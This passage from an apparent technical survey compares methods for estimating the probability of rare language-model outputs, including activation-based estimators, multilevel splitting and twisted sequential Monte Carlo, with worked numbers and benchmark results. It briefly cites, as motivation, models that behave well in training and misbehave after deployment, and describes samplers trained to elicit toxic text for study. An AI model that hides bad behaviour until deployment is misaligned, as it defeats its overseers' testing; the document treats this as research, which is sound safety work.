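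This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, but it has two weaknesses. Wu and Hilton give no figures for the plateau, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. Their code also contained the bug in the search for y's direction that Parulekar and Liu later corrected. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs there but expected no effect on the results. A different direction changes how strongly y and z depend on each other, so the loss might level off lower with the corrected code.

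Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs also suggest that noise is a small part of QLD's error. They estimated 264 targets five times each. QLD's estimates for one token typically varied by no more than about 10% from run to run, but the standard deviation of its average error across tokens was 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4 to 60.

They found that QLD usually overestimates probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, so activations with high enough values of both y and z are more common among QLD's artificial pairs than among real inputs. This could happen if one unusual kind of input produced extreme values of y, another produced extreme values of z, and no input produced both, because QLD would still combine them.

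Parulekar and Liu attribute the bias to heavy tails and outliers in language-model activations, which can survive whitening. They measured the outliers before and after whitening but did not test whether the outliers cause the overestimates.

### Why MHIS overtook ITGIS

ITGIS led on the 1-layer model, but MHIS was slightly ahead on the 2-layer model and clearly ahead on the 4-layer one. Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores.

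The results for individual input distributions fit this explanation only loosely. MHIS beat ITGIS on three of the eight distributions in the 1-layer model, four in the 2-layer model and five in the 4-layer model. ITGIS did better on spanish and camel at every model size.

The clearest support comes from icl, the template where the model must infer the next word's first letter from earlier pairs. As the models grew, ITGIS's loss on icl rose from 0.80 to 1.64 and then 2.30, while MHIS's fell from 1.23 to 1.05 and then 0.55. The best temperature ARC's search found for ITGIS was also much higher on the 4-layer model (3.34) than on the 2-layer model (0.30). A temperature that high makes the tilt very weak, which is what we would expect if average slopes predicted the target logit badly.

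Tuning could have produced part of the pattern, since ARC chose each temperature from only nine values using 100 tokens. A direct test would measure how well a sum of single-token effects predicts the target logit in each model. If the explanation is right, the prediction should get worse as models get larger, and ITGIS should do worst where the prediction is worst.

The crossover also appears without ARC's fitted correction. On Parulekar and Liu's unfitted score, ITGIS did better than MHIS on the 1-layer model, about as well on the 2-layer model, and much worse on the 4-layer model.

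### Whether extra compute explains the ranking

The importance samplers used more compute than QLD because they needed backward passes and a new run for every target. In one set of timings by Parulekar and Liu, an estimate for one token took 1.3 seconds with QLD, 72 seconds with ITGIS and 132 seconds with MHIS. The QLD figure leaves out the model runs, which all target tokens share.

The samplers' extra compute is unlikely to explain the 2024 result, because QLD's performance plateaued and was still worse than theirs even when QLD used many more samples. The extra compute matters more when choosing a method, because a user who wants hundreds of estimates might accept QLD's larger errors for its speed.

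Naive sampling is also an option for such a user, since it can reuse its draws for every token too. For 256 tokens, MHIS takes about 25 million steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the same compute would cover about 75 million ordinary draws. With 75 million draws, naive sampling has a relative standard error of 4% for a probability of 10⁻⁵, 12% for 10⁻⁶ and 36% for 10⁻⁷. MHIS's typical error on the 4-layer model was a factor of about 5, even after the fit.

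For a survey of many outputs, naive sampling would therefore beat MHIS on the more common half of the benchmark's range. It would still fail on the rarest tokens, since a token with probability 10⁻⁸ would have only about an even chance of appearing in the samples at all. ARC's results support importance sampling mainly for estimating the probability of one output or a few.

*Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a later workshop poster by Cao, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), introduces a version of MHIS with delayed acceptance. In general, delayed acceptance screens each candidate with an approximation that takes less compute, and runs the full model only on candidates that pass. Yang and colleagues credit Cao, Betancourt and colleagues with improving computational efficiency in ARC's setting.

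Suppose the full acceptance ratio for a candidate is 0.25 and the quick approximation gives 0.5. The candidate passes the screen with probability 0.5. If it passes, the program runs the model and accepts the candidate with probability 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the overall chance of acceptance is still 0.25. Dividing by the approximate ratio corrects for the screen and keeps the walk's long-run frequencies right.

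A poor approximation rejects good moves. If it gives 0.1 in the same example, the candidate passes only 10% of the time, and the second step cannot recover the rejected candidates. Delayed acceptance can reduce the computation each step needs, but it leaves the proposal distribution q unchanged, so a walk that cannot reach some cluster of triggers would still be unable to reach it.

### Scoring the raw estimates

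Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so it does not need ARC's fitted correction. They call it Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability μ and an estimate m, it is

μ^(α−2) · ∫ (t − μ)/(t + ε)^α dt, integrated from μ to m.

The integral runs from the truth to the estimate and adds up the distance from the truth along the way. The denominator gives more weight to distances near zero, and α controls how much more. The factor in front makes a tenfold error count about the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

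With ε = 0, the new loss is Itakura–Saito loss at α = 2 and squared error at α = 0, apart from constant factors. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor have the same loss. Higher values of α penalise underestimates more. Like Itakura–Saito loss, the new loss is a proper scoring rule.

The table gives the loss for some typical errors, using the values of ε from Parulekar and Liu's main results.

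| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Zero, when μ = 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 3,000 |
| Zero, when μ = 10⁻⁷ | 330 | 300,000 |
| Zero, when μ = 10⁻⁵ | 3,400 | 30,000,000 |

An estimate of zero incurs a finite but very large loss, especially for the more common tokens. This greatly raises the average losses of ITGIS and MHIS, which often returned zero for the rarest targets. On the 4-layer model at α = 1.5, QLD had an average loss of 47, compared with 380 for MHIS and 707 for ITGIS. If the targets were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, returning zero for every token would give an average loss of about 720.

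ARC's score measures how informative an estimate would be to somebody who already knew how to interpret it, while the unfitted score measures how close the estimate is to the true probability. The method that is exact above 10⁻⁷ and returns zero below it would top ARC's ranking with a fitted loss of 0.4, but at α = 1.5 its unfitted loss would be about 64, worse than QLD's on the 4-layer model.

A sensible user would compromise between the two by treating a zero as "too rare for this search to find" and replacing it with a small positive number. There is no rule for choosing that number. If naive sampling gets no hits, it at least gives an upper bound on μ, but an importance sampler may return zero because its proposal missed the event.

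The samplers' losses also depend on ε, which determines the penalty for an estimate of zero. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew, and at the largest values their ranking relative to the other methods changed. Parulekar and Liu also used ARC's temperatures, which ARC had not chosen for this score, and their own corrected version of QLD.

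### Multilevel splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also proposed a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Multilevel splitting, which comes from statistical physics and particle simulation, breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common steps. The program estimates the chance that a score reaches a nearby threshold, then the chance that it reaches the next one from there, and so on up to a distant threshold, and multiplies these chances together.

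An earlier application in computer vision moved images towards a failure by small changes. Text is harder to move in this way because tokens are discrete. GA-AMLS avoids the problem by moving the model's final activations, which are lists of 512 continuous numbers. For each target token, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the final activations and whiten them. Different target tokens can share these runs.
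2. Use a simple probability distribution, called the prior, to describe the whitened activations.
3. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activations, known as particles. Score each one by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token.
4. Set a threshold that 40% of the particles reach. Discard the rest, and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
5. Move every particle by 900 steps of a Metropolis–Hastings walk that follows the prior. Reject any step that takes the score below the threshold.
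6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches zero, where the target token has the highest logit.

The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions. If 40% survive each time, a probability of 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 levels, because 0.4¹⁸ is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The walk in step 5 is necessary because copying alone produces duplicates, which add no information about the next threshold. The walk uses the gradient of the prior to propose moves towards typical activations, while the rising threshold pushes the particles towards the target.

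If the walk mixes perfectly, multilevel splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability under the prior. How close this is to the probability under real inputs depends on how well the prior describes activations far from the average.

Parulekar and Liu gave each of the 512 coordinates an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. It exceeds 6 about once in a thousand draws, compared with about once in a billion for a standard Gaussian. QLD and GA-AMLS both assume independence, but QLD assumes it between two parts of real activations, while GA-AMLS assumes it between all the coordinates of an artificial distribution that a user can inspect and replace.

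### Results by model size

The table gives each method's average loss over the eight input distributions, as Parulekar and Liu report it.

| Model and setting | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 312,000 | 84,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers, α = 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
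| 4 layers, α = 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

When the loss treats overestimates and underestimates equally, GA-AMLS did clearly better than QLD on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and about equally well on the 2-layer model. It beat QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations. Hex caused the near tie on the 2-layer model. Without Hex, the averages for that model would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

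None of these averages is good in absolute terms. Guessing 10⁻⁷ for every token is never wrong by more than a factor of 100 on this benchmark, so at α = 1.5 the loss on any token is at most about 16. Every average in the table's first three rows is higher than that. The average loss from always guessing 10⁻⁷ would be about 5 if the targets were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.

On this score, a constant guess based only on the range of the answers would have done better on average than any of the four methods, but Parulekar and Liu did not include one among their baselines. Knowing the range is an unfair advantage, though, and a few very bad estimates can dominate a method's average. A single estimate of zero for a token with probability 10⁻⁵ adds 13 to the average over 256 tokens.

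When the loss penalises underestimates more heavily, at α = 2, QLD beats GA-AMLS at every model size. GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the truth but vary more between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Some are therefore far too low, which produces very large losses at α = 2. QLD tends to overestimate, so it avoids most such errors. However, its average loss of 14,600 on hex in the 2-layer model is hard to explain unless it also returned some zeros, because its smallest possible positive estimate is 1/65,536², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

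Parulekar and Liu conclude that the right estimator depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. They suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing product safety, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks.

But a cautious user can multiply a more central estimate by a safety factor instead of choosing a method that happens to overestimate. If an estimator's errors are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, multiplying every estimate by 14 reduces the expected Itakura–Saito loss from about 13 to 2.7. The factor is hard to choose because the spread of the errors on very rare outputs is unknown, though tests on more common outputs would give a rough idea of it.

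GA-AMLS also used more compute than the other methods, at about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per token by Parulekar and Liu's counts, compared with 7 × 10¹³ for MHIS and 3 × 10¹² for QLD. GA-AMLS did roughly 40 times as many operations as MHIS, though it was only 3 to 7 times slower than the importance samplers. The importance samplers might have returned fewer zeros with 40 times as many steps. QLD's plateau suggests that it would have gained less from extra compute.

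### A prior that fits the tails

GA-AMLS depends heavily on the choice of prior. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 target tokens from each of three distributions in the 2-layer model, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. On hex, none of the estimates were that low with three degrees of freedom, which gives the prior the heaviest tails. The share rose to 8% with the standard five, 50% with ten and 92% with a Gaussian. Estimates on the colon and english distributions were much less sensitive to the prior.

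They also tried a prior in which extreme values tend to occur in many coordinates at once. The failure rate on hex fell from 8% to zero, and they took this as evidence that the independence assumption causes some of the failures. But with 12 tokens, 8% is a single token, and they ran each only once.

The walk seems to be a smaller problem. In the runs examined, the correlation between a particle's earlier and later scores faded within tens of steps, far fewer than the 900 in the walk. The program also accepted close to 57% of moves, its target rate, even in runs whose estimates were much too low. A poor fit between the prior and the real activations is therefore the more likely cause of the low estimates.

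A user can tune the prior on outputs common enough to count in samples. Parulekar and Liu did this with 100 tokens whose probabilities were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. The typical loss for Gaussian priors was about five times that for the matching Student-t priors. The method then relies on the prior staying accurate much further into the tail, where nobody has observed any activations.

GA-AMLS can also give a positive estimate for an output whose true probability is zero, because its prior allows activations that would lead to that output but that no sequence of tokens produces. QLD can make the same error because it combines parts of different activations. With importance sampling, every positive estimate comes from at least one real input that a person can check, so this error cannot occur.

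The benchmark cannot detect false alarms of this kind because its targets are all tokens that appeared in the reference sample. A method is not penalized for giving a probability of 10⁻⁸ to a token that never appears. A fairer test of activation-based methods would include such tokens.

### Noise in the reference values

The relative standard error of the reference values falls from about 48% at a probability of 10⁻⁹ to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. Yang and colleagues criticise some earlier work, including ARC's, for relying on reference values based on few hits.

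This noise is too small to explain the overall differences between the methods. At a probability of 10⁻⁹ it is about 0.2 orders of magnitude, and the methods' errors vary by much more than that. It matters more when two methods have similar errors, or when a score gives extra weight to the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated their comparison, first without tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, then without those that appeared fewer than 50 times. After these exclusions, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD when they penalized both kinds of error equally, especially on the 2-layer model. It stayed ahead when they gave rarer tokens more weight.

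GA-AMLS's advantage over QLD is mostly on the rarest targets. For tokens that appeared 5 to 19 times, with probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in a billion, GA-AMLS had a loss of about 18 on each model, while QLD's ranged from 95 to 139. GA-AMLS also had a lower loss on all three models for tokens that appeared 50 to 199 times, whose reference values are reliable enough for the comparison. For tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better on the two larger models, with a loss of 10 against GA-AMLS's 31 on the 4-layer model.

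All this evidence comes from the same three small models, with independent random tokens as inputs and a single token as output. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether the methods' error patterns, or the Student-t prior, would hold for models of modern size.

### What the result means for ARC's programme

The commenter who called ARC's paper a negative result for its research programme was judging it by ARC's own scores, and the description is fair for those scores. The plateau also supports this description, since it points to QLD's central independence assumption. The 2026 scores weaken it, because QLD's raw numbers were closer to the truth than the importance samplers' were. But those scores do little to vindicate QLD, since a constant guess would have done better.

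Wu and Hilton's reason to keep studying activation-based methods does not depend on which method won. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use low-probability estimates to make bad behaviour rarer, including in models that act well in training and misbehave only after deployment. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that trigger the output and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. An activation-based estimate could provide a training signal even when no search has found a trigger, so Wu and Hilton regard it as a potentially new way to reduce the risk.

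QLD's bias could be a bigger problem for training than for measurement. Its estimate depends only on the separate distributions of y and z, while the true probability also depends on how they vary together. Training could therefore lower the estimate without making the harmful output less likely.

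## How does sequential Monte Carlo use twist functions to reach rare outputs?

In this setting, the prompt is fixed and the answer is random. A language model writes the answer one token at a time, so a program can inspect a partial answer and decide whether to continue it. Sequential Monte Carlo does this for many partial answers at once. Like multilevel splitting, it breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, but its steps are token positions instead of score thresholds.

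### Extend, weight, resample

The program starts with K empty answers, called particles. At each token position it performs three operations:

1. Extend every particle by one token from a proposal distribution, which can be the model itself.
2. Give every particle a weight. The weight corrects for the proposal and is higher for partial answers that look closer to the event. After the last token it also includes the real test, so an answer that does not show the event gets a weight of zero.
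3. Resample, by drawing K particles with replacement from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Promising particles tend to get several copies, and others disappear.

The estimate of μ is the product of the average weights at all T steps:

estimate = w̄₁ · w̄₂ · … · w̄_T.

Multiplying by the average weight keeps the copying of promising particles from inflating the estimate. Suppose three particles have weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.2. Resampling gives them 2, 1 and 0 copies on average, and multiplying these numbers by 0.2 gives back the original weights. Each partial answer therefore contributes, on average, as much as it would in ordinary importance sampling.

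The estimate is unbiased for any number of particles, unlike the self-normalised estimate from MHIS. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove this by treating the whole run, including the choices of which particles to copy, as one importance-sampling draw from a larger space. (Their pseudocode ends the product at step T − 1, which would leave out the final test. Their equation for the estimate includes it.)

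### An event in six steps

Suppose an answer has six tokens, and the event occurs when all six pass a test. Each token passes with probability 0.1, regardless of the tokens before it, so the event has probability μ = 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 complete answers, naive sampling produces an average of 0.001 hits, and its estimate of μ has a relative standard error of about 3,200%.

We now run sequential Monte Carlo with 1,000 particles, using the model as the proposal. Each particle gets a weight of 1 if its newest token passed and 0 if it failed. About 100 particles pass the first test. Resampling turns them back into 1,000 particles, about 100 of those pass the second test, and so on. The estimate is the product of the six pass fractions, each close to 0.1.

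Each fraction has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The six stages are independent, so their product has a relative variance of 1.009⁶ − 1, or about 0.055, and a relative standard error of roughly 23%. Naive sampling would need about 18 million answers to match this precision. The particles generated only 6,000 tokens, the same number as in 1,000 ordinary answers.

This gain depends on detecting failed particles early. The next table shows what happens if the program receives the results less often and resamples only when it receives them.

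| When the program learns which particles have failed | Relative standard error, 1,000 particles |
|---|---|
| After every token | 23% |
| After every second token | 57% |
| After every third token | 170% |
| Only after the last token | 3,200% |

In the last row, all the weights are equal until the answers are complete, so the method is the same as naive sampling and the estimate is the fraction of hits. Resampling after every token would do slightly worse, at about 3,300%, because random copying replaces some answers with duplicates of others. To avoid this, a program can resample only when the effective sample size of the weights falls below a chosen level.

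A misleading score can be worse than no score. Suppose a second, equally likely route also leads to the event, but its partial answers look like failures until the last token. If these partial answers get a weight of exactly 0, the program always discards them, and the estimate averages half the true probability. A small positive weight makes the estimate unbiased again, but most runs will still miss the second route, as they did with the one-route proposal in importance sampling.

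### Constraints that a program can check early

For some events, a program can test partial answers directly. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of continuing "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Even if the program masks every token that would break the rule before each draw, the model can start a long word such as "mortgage" with a permitted piece, "mortg", and then have no natural way to continue.

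Lew and colleagues keep the mask as the proposal and weight each particle by the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. If the permitted tokens had 90%, the weight is 0.9. After "mortg", they might have 0.1%, so the weight is 0.001 and resampling will probably drop that particle. The weights therefore penalise an early choice once its consequences appear. The product of each step's average weight is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the unmasked model would obey the rule.

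Copies of a particle also reduce the computation. They share the same beginning, so the program computes the model's activations for that beginning only once and stores them. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) is part of the same line of work on controlling a model's output.

Few events that matter for safety can be checked at almost every token, as a word-length rule can. Whether a story is toxic or a plan is harmful may be unclear until the end, which puts the method in the last row of the table unless something can predict the outcome from a partial answer.

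### The ideal score for a partial answer

A twist function ψ makes that prediction. Let h be a partial answer and p(h) the model's probability of producing it. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo aims to distribute the particles at each step in proportion to

p(h)·ψ(h),

which is known as the twisted intermediate target. For complete answers, the real test replaces ψ, so the final target is the model's distribution restricted to the event.

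The best ψ follows from a short calculation. The perfect proposal gives each answer y that shows the event the probability p(y)/μ. Particles that will end up with this distribution must already have the right distribution over beginnings. Adding up p(y)/μ over all event answers that begin with h gives

p(h)·Pr(event | h)/μ.

The ideal twist is therefore Pr(event | h), the chance that the model reaches the event if it continues from h. Multiplying it by a constant at any step makes no difference, because resampling depends only on comparisons between partial answers of the same length, and the constant cancels in the product of the weights.

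Suppose 99% of answers start with token A and reach the event with probability 10⁻⁶, while 1% start with B and reach it with probability 10⁻³. The ideal twist for B is 1,000 times the ideal twist for A, and about 91% of the answers that reach the event start with B.

With any proposal q, extending h by a token v gives the incremental weight

w = [p(v | h)/q(v | h)] · ψ(hv)/ψ(h),

where hv is the extended answer and ψ of the empty answer is 1. The first factor corrects for the proposal. The second measures how much the new token improved the prospects of reaching the event. If the model itself is the proposal, only the second factor remains.

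### From a twist to a proposal

Using the model as the proposal is wasteful, because the program generates many poor tokens and then discards them. A twist can also guide the choice of token. Zhao and colleagues show that, for a given twist, the proposal with the lowest variance in the incremental weight is

q(v | h) = p(v | h)·ψ(hv) / Σ_u p(u | h)·ψ(hu),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. They call it the twist-induced proposal. The incremental weight becomes

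w = Σ_u p(u | h)·ψ(hu) / ψ(h),

which no longer depends on which token the program drew. In the six-step example, this proposal draws a passing token every time and gives it a weight of 0.1, so a single particle returns exactly 10⁻⁶.

The ideal twist does the same for any event. The chance of reaching the event from h is the average of the chances after each possible next token, so the sum in the numerator equals ψ(h) and every weight after the first is 1. The first weight is Σ_u p(u)·ψ(u), which is μ. As Yang and colleagues point out, a program that had the ideal twist would therefore already have μ.

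With an approximate twist, the weights vary, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as ψ is positive wherever the event is still possible. Zhao and colleagues keep ψ positive by having a neural network output its logarithm.

Using the induced proposal for the last token would require running the real test for every possible token, and the test may be a large classifier. Zhao and colleagues instead choose the token with a learned approximation, run the real test only on the completed answer, and multiply the weight by the ratio of the real score to the approximate one.

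### Learning a twist from contrasts

Zhao and colleagues train the twist with a method they call contrastive twist learning. For each length, it minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution of partial answers, among answers that show the event, to the twisted target p(h)·ψ(h). The gradient for each length is a difference between two averages:

(average of ∇log ψ over beginnings of event answers) − (average of ∇log ψ over beginnings that the current twist favours).

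A training step raises ψ on the first group and lowers it on the second. When the two groups have the same distribution, the changes cancel and the twist matches its ideal, up to a constant at each length. Every beginning of a complete event answer is a positive example, so one such answer provides an example at every length.

Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence because it heavily penalises a twist that is too low on beginnings that lead to the event. Resampling with such a twist would remove good particles early, and the program could not recover them.

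For a yes-or-no event, a program can get exact positive examples by running the model and keeping only the answers that pass the test (rejection sampling). Approximate positive examples come from running the sampler with its current twist and weighting the finished answers by the real test. The negative examples are always approximate because the twisted target's normalising constant is unknown.

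They compared this method with three other ways of training a twist:

- Soft Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, uses the fact that the ideal twist equals the average of the twists one token later. It penalises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two.
- SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish beginnings of event answers from ordinary beginnings. The classifier's odds give the twist.
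- FUDGE lets the model finish each partial answer and trains a classifier to predict whether the result will show the event.

They also tested two methods that train a proposal directly, without a twist function. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(target‖proposal), and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for fine-tuning chatbots, minimises KL(proposal‖target).

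Scores from a directly trained proposal can't be used as a twist without adjustment, because the proposal only needs them to compare next tokens after the same beginning, while resampling uses them to compare particles with different beginnings. Multiplying all the scores after one beginning by 100 leaves the proposal unchanged but makes resampling favour that beginning 100 times as much. Zhao and colleagues found that resampling with scores from a trained proposal could give worse results than not resampling at all.

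### Experiments with small models

The experiment closest to rare-event estimation used a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The model added ten tokens to the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a", and the event was a text that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one such text by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, which suggests a probability between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

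Zhao and colleagues compared four samplers, with the plain model or the twist-induced proposal, and with or without resampling:

| Proposal | Without resampling | With resampling |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Usually found no toxic text | Accurate with many particles |
| Twist-induced | Accurate with few particles | Accurate with few particles |

The twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling was essential when the model was the proposal, but made no difference when the twist guided the choice of tokens. So in this experiment the best method was in effect ordinary importance sampling with a learned proposal. Resampling might matter more with longer answers or a less accurate twist, since small errors in the weights accumulate over many tokens.

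These comparisons leave out the compute used to train the twist. Training took 5,000 updates with 1,000 samples each, or about 5 million texts. If the event had a probability of one in 300,000, naive sampling with 5 million texts would find about 17 toxic ones and estimate the probability with a relative standard error of about 24%. The twist therefore saves little or no compute for a single estimate of an event this rare. It is more useful to someone who wants thousands of toxic texts, for instance to train a safer model, because the trained sampler can keep producing them with little compute.

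The other experiments compared the training methods on less extreme targets. One weighted 20-token stories by the classifier's probability of toxicity, instead of accepting or rejecting them at a threshold. Another used GPT-2 Medium to continue "I bought this" and weighted the result by the probability that it was a one-star review. In the third, an infilling task, the model had to write 15 tokens that led into a given ten-token sequence. The table gives KL(target‖proposal), where lower is better.

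| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

Importance sampling needs a number of draws roughly equal to the exponential of this divergence, according to Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. For toxic stories, that is about 3 draws with contrastive twist learning and 7 with FUDGE, so the choice of method hardly matters. For infilling, it is about 130 with DPG, 7,000 with contrastive twist learning and 400 million with FUDGE. The infilling figures are rough because they are averages over 2,000 sequences, but they show how quickly a learned proposal can become inadequate for a harder target.

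Contrastive twist learning had the lowest KL(target‖proposal) on the first two tasks, but only by a small margin over DPG on toxic stories. PPO had the lowest KL(proposal‖target) on toxic stories, at 0.98 against 1.11. That divergence can be low even when the proposal misses part of the target, so it is the wrong one for judging an importance sampler. DPG did clearly better than the other methods on infilling, where exact positive examples were available for training. Zhao and colleagues suggest using DPG when such examples exist and contrastive twist learning when they do not.

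A single linear layer on top of the language model was too limited to serve as the twist function. A small three-layer network on top of the frozen model generally worked well and added little computation. Infilling required a separate transformer, which roughly doubled the computation for generating text.

### Bounds from both sides

Zhao and colleagues judged accuracy with a lower and an upper bound on log μ. (When the target uses graded scores instead of a yes-or-no event, μ stands for the average score under the model, also called the normalising constant.)

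The lower bound is the average log of the estimate over many runs. The estimate equals μ on average, and the logarithm curves downwards, so the average log can't exceed log μ. The more the estimates vary, the further the bound falls below log μ. A run without hits would give an estimate of zero, whose log is minus infinity, so the toxicity experiment added 10⁻¹⁶ to the score of every text. This put the lower bound near −36 for a sampler that found nothing.

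For the upper bound, the program plants one exact sample from the target, meaning a real event answer drawn with the correct probability, among the particles. At each step it keeps at least one copy of the planted answer while the other particles evolve as usual. This changes how likely each possible run is. A run that returns the estimate m becomes m/μ times as likely as before, so the procedure favours runs with high estimates. Writing R for m/μ, the average logarithm is now

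log μ + E[R·log R],

where the expectation is over ordinary runs. R averages 1 and R·log R curves upwards, so the added term can't be negative.

With naive sampling, the two bounds are far apart. If μ = 10⁻⁶ and we take 1,000 draws, an ordinary run almost always returns zero, while a run with a planted hit returns at least 1/1,000. The true value lies between them. A good sampler finds hits much like the planted one on its own, so the bounds nearly meet. The gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the sampler's output distribution and the target, so a small gap means the two distributions are close.

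The planted sample has to be exact because an approximate one would miss the same outputs that the sampler misses. In the earlier two-route example, an exact sample would take the neglected route half the time. Planting a sample that took this route could raise the estimate more than a millionfold, which would expose the problem. A sample from the flawed proposal would almost never take that route, so the supposed upper bound would be near half the true value.

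But exact samples are hard to get for rare events. Zhao and colleagues used 20 runs for each point they plotted, each with its own randomly chosen exact sample. Collecting 20 exact samples by rejection takes about 20/μ draws, and counting those draws already gives an estimate of μ with a standard error of about 22%. The upper bound is therefore most useful for testing a method on moderately rare events before applying it to rarer ones, where the same check would take too many draws.

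Infilling avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues let the model generate 25 tokens and then treat the last ten as the given sequence. The first 15 are automatically an exact sample of what the model generates before those ten. But this works only for sequences the model has just generated, so it can't provide an exact sample for a rare output chosen in advance.

### The first hit

Training has a similar difficulty. An untrained twist is close to 1 for every partial answer, so the sampler at first draws from a distribution close to the original model's. If the event is yes-or-no and no answer in a batch is a hit, all the final weights are zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that training gets no signal until the first hit, so they used graded targets when comparing training methods.

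With 5 million training samples, as in the toxicity experiment, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶ is almost certain to appear. At 10⁻⁷ the chance is 39%, and at 10⁻⁹ it is 0.5%. So contrastive twist learning on a yes-or-no event needs about as many samples as naive sampling to produce the first example of a rare output, though it can make that output common afterward. Yang and colleagues raise the same objection and train their own proposals on a smoother substitute for the event.

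A developer can also train a twist on a substitute for the real target. The estimate is unbiased whichever target is used in training, because the final weight always includes the real test. For example, a developer could train the twist on a classifier's probability of toxicity, then estimate how often that probability exceeds 99%. They could also start with a low threshold and raise it gradually, as the cross-entropy method does. Both approaches require a score that rises as the output gets closer to the event. But an event may naturally have only a yes-or-no description, as in Yang and colleagues' example of an agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls.

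Even when hits are available, their quality affects the result. In a separate test on toxic stories with equal numbers of samples, contrastive twist learning reached a divergence of 2.68 with exact positive examples and 3.22 with approximate ones, while DPG reached 1.50 and 2.48. On the reviews, where the target was less rare, exact examples made little difference to either method.

### A twist over random inputs

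Wu and Hilton describe the methods of Zhao and colleagues as more advanced versions of their own importance samplers, though they did not run them. In ARC's setting, the particles would be partial inputs. For a target token t and an input of k tokens, the ideal twist after i tokens is

ψ(x₁…x_i) = Pr[M_t(x) > M_j(x) for every other token j | x₁…x_i],

where the remaining tokens x_{i+1}…x_k come from the input distribution. The twist would have to predict, from the start of a random string, how likely the rest of the string is to make t the top token.

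ITGIS amounts to a simple guess at this function. Its twist is

exp((s₁(x₁) + … + s_i(x_i))/T),

with one gradient score for each position. Putting this into the formula for the twist-induced proposal gives exactly the ITGIS proposal. All the incremental weights before the final test are then the same for every particle, so resampling would add nothing. A learned twist is more general because the score of a token can depend on the tokens before it.

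In the earlier example, the event is that the last two tokens match, and all V tokens are equally likely. The ideal twist is 1/V for every partial input until the last position, where it is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The proposal induced by this twist copies the second-to-last token into the last position, so a single particle gives the exact answer.

A twist function could also help sample from the MHIS proposal, which favours inputs in proportion to exp(M_t(x)/T). Sampling from this proposal left to right would require the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) over all possible endings of a partial input. If a good twist approximated that average, a program could draw separate inputs without a random walk and estimate Z without bias.

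Without a learned twist, sequential Monte Carlo does not help here. Wu and Hilton note that the infilling algorithm of Lew and colleagues gives no benefit over naive sampling when all tokens except the last are independent. That algorithm fills a gap with tokens from the model, then weights the result by how likely it makes the known text that follows. In ARC's setting, the gap is the whole random input and the known text is the single target token, so no weight changes until the input is complete, as in the last row of the six-step table.

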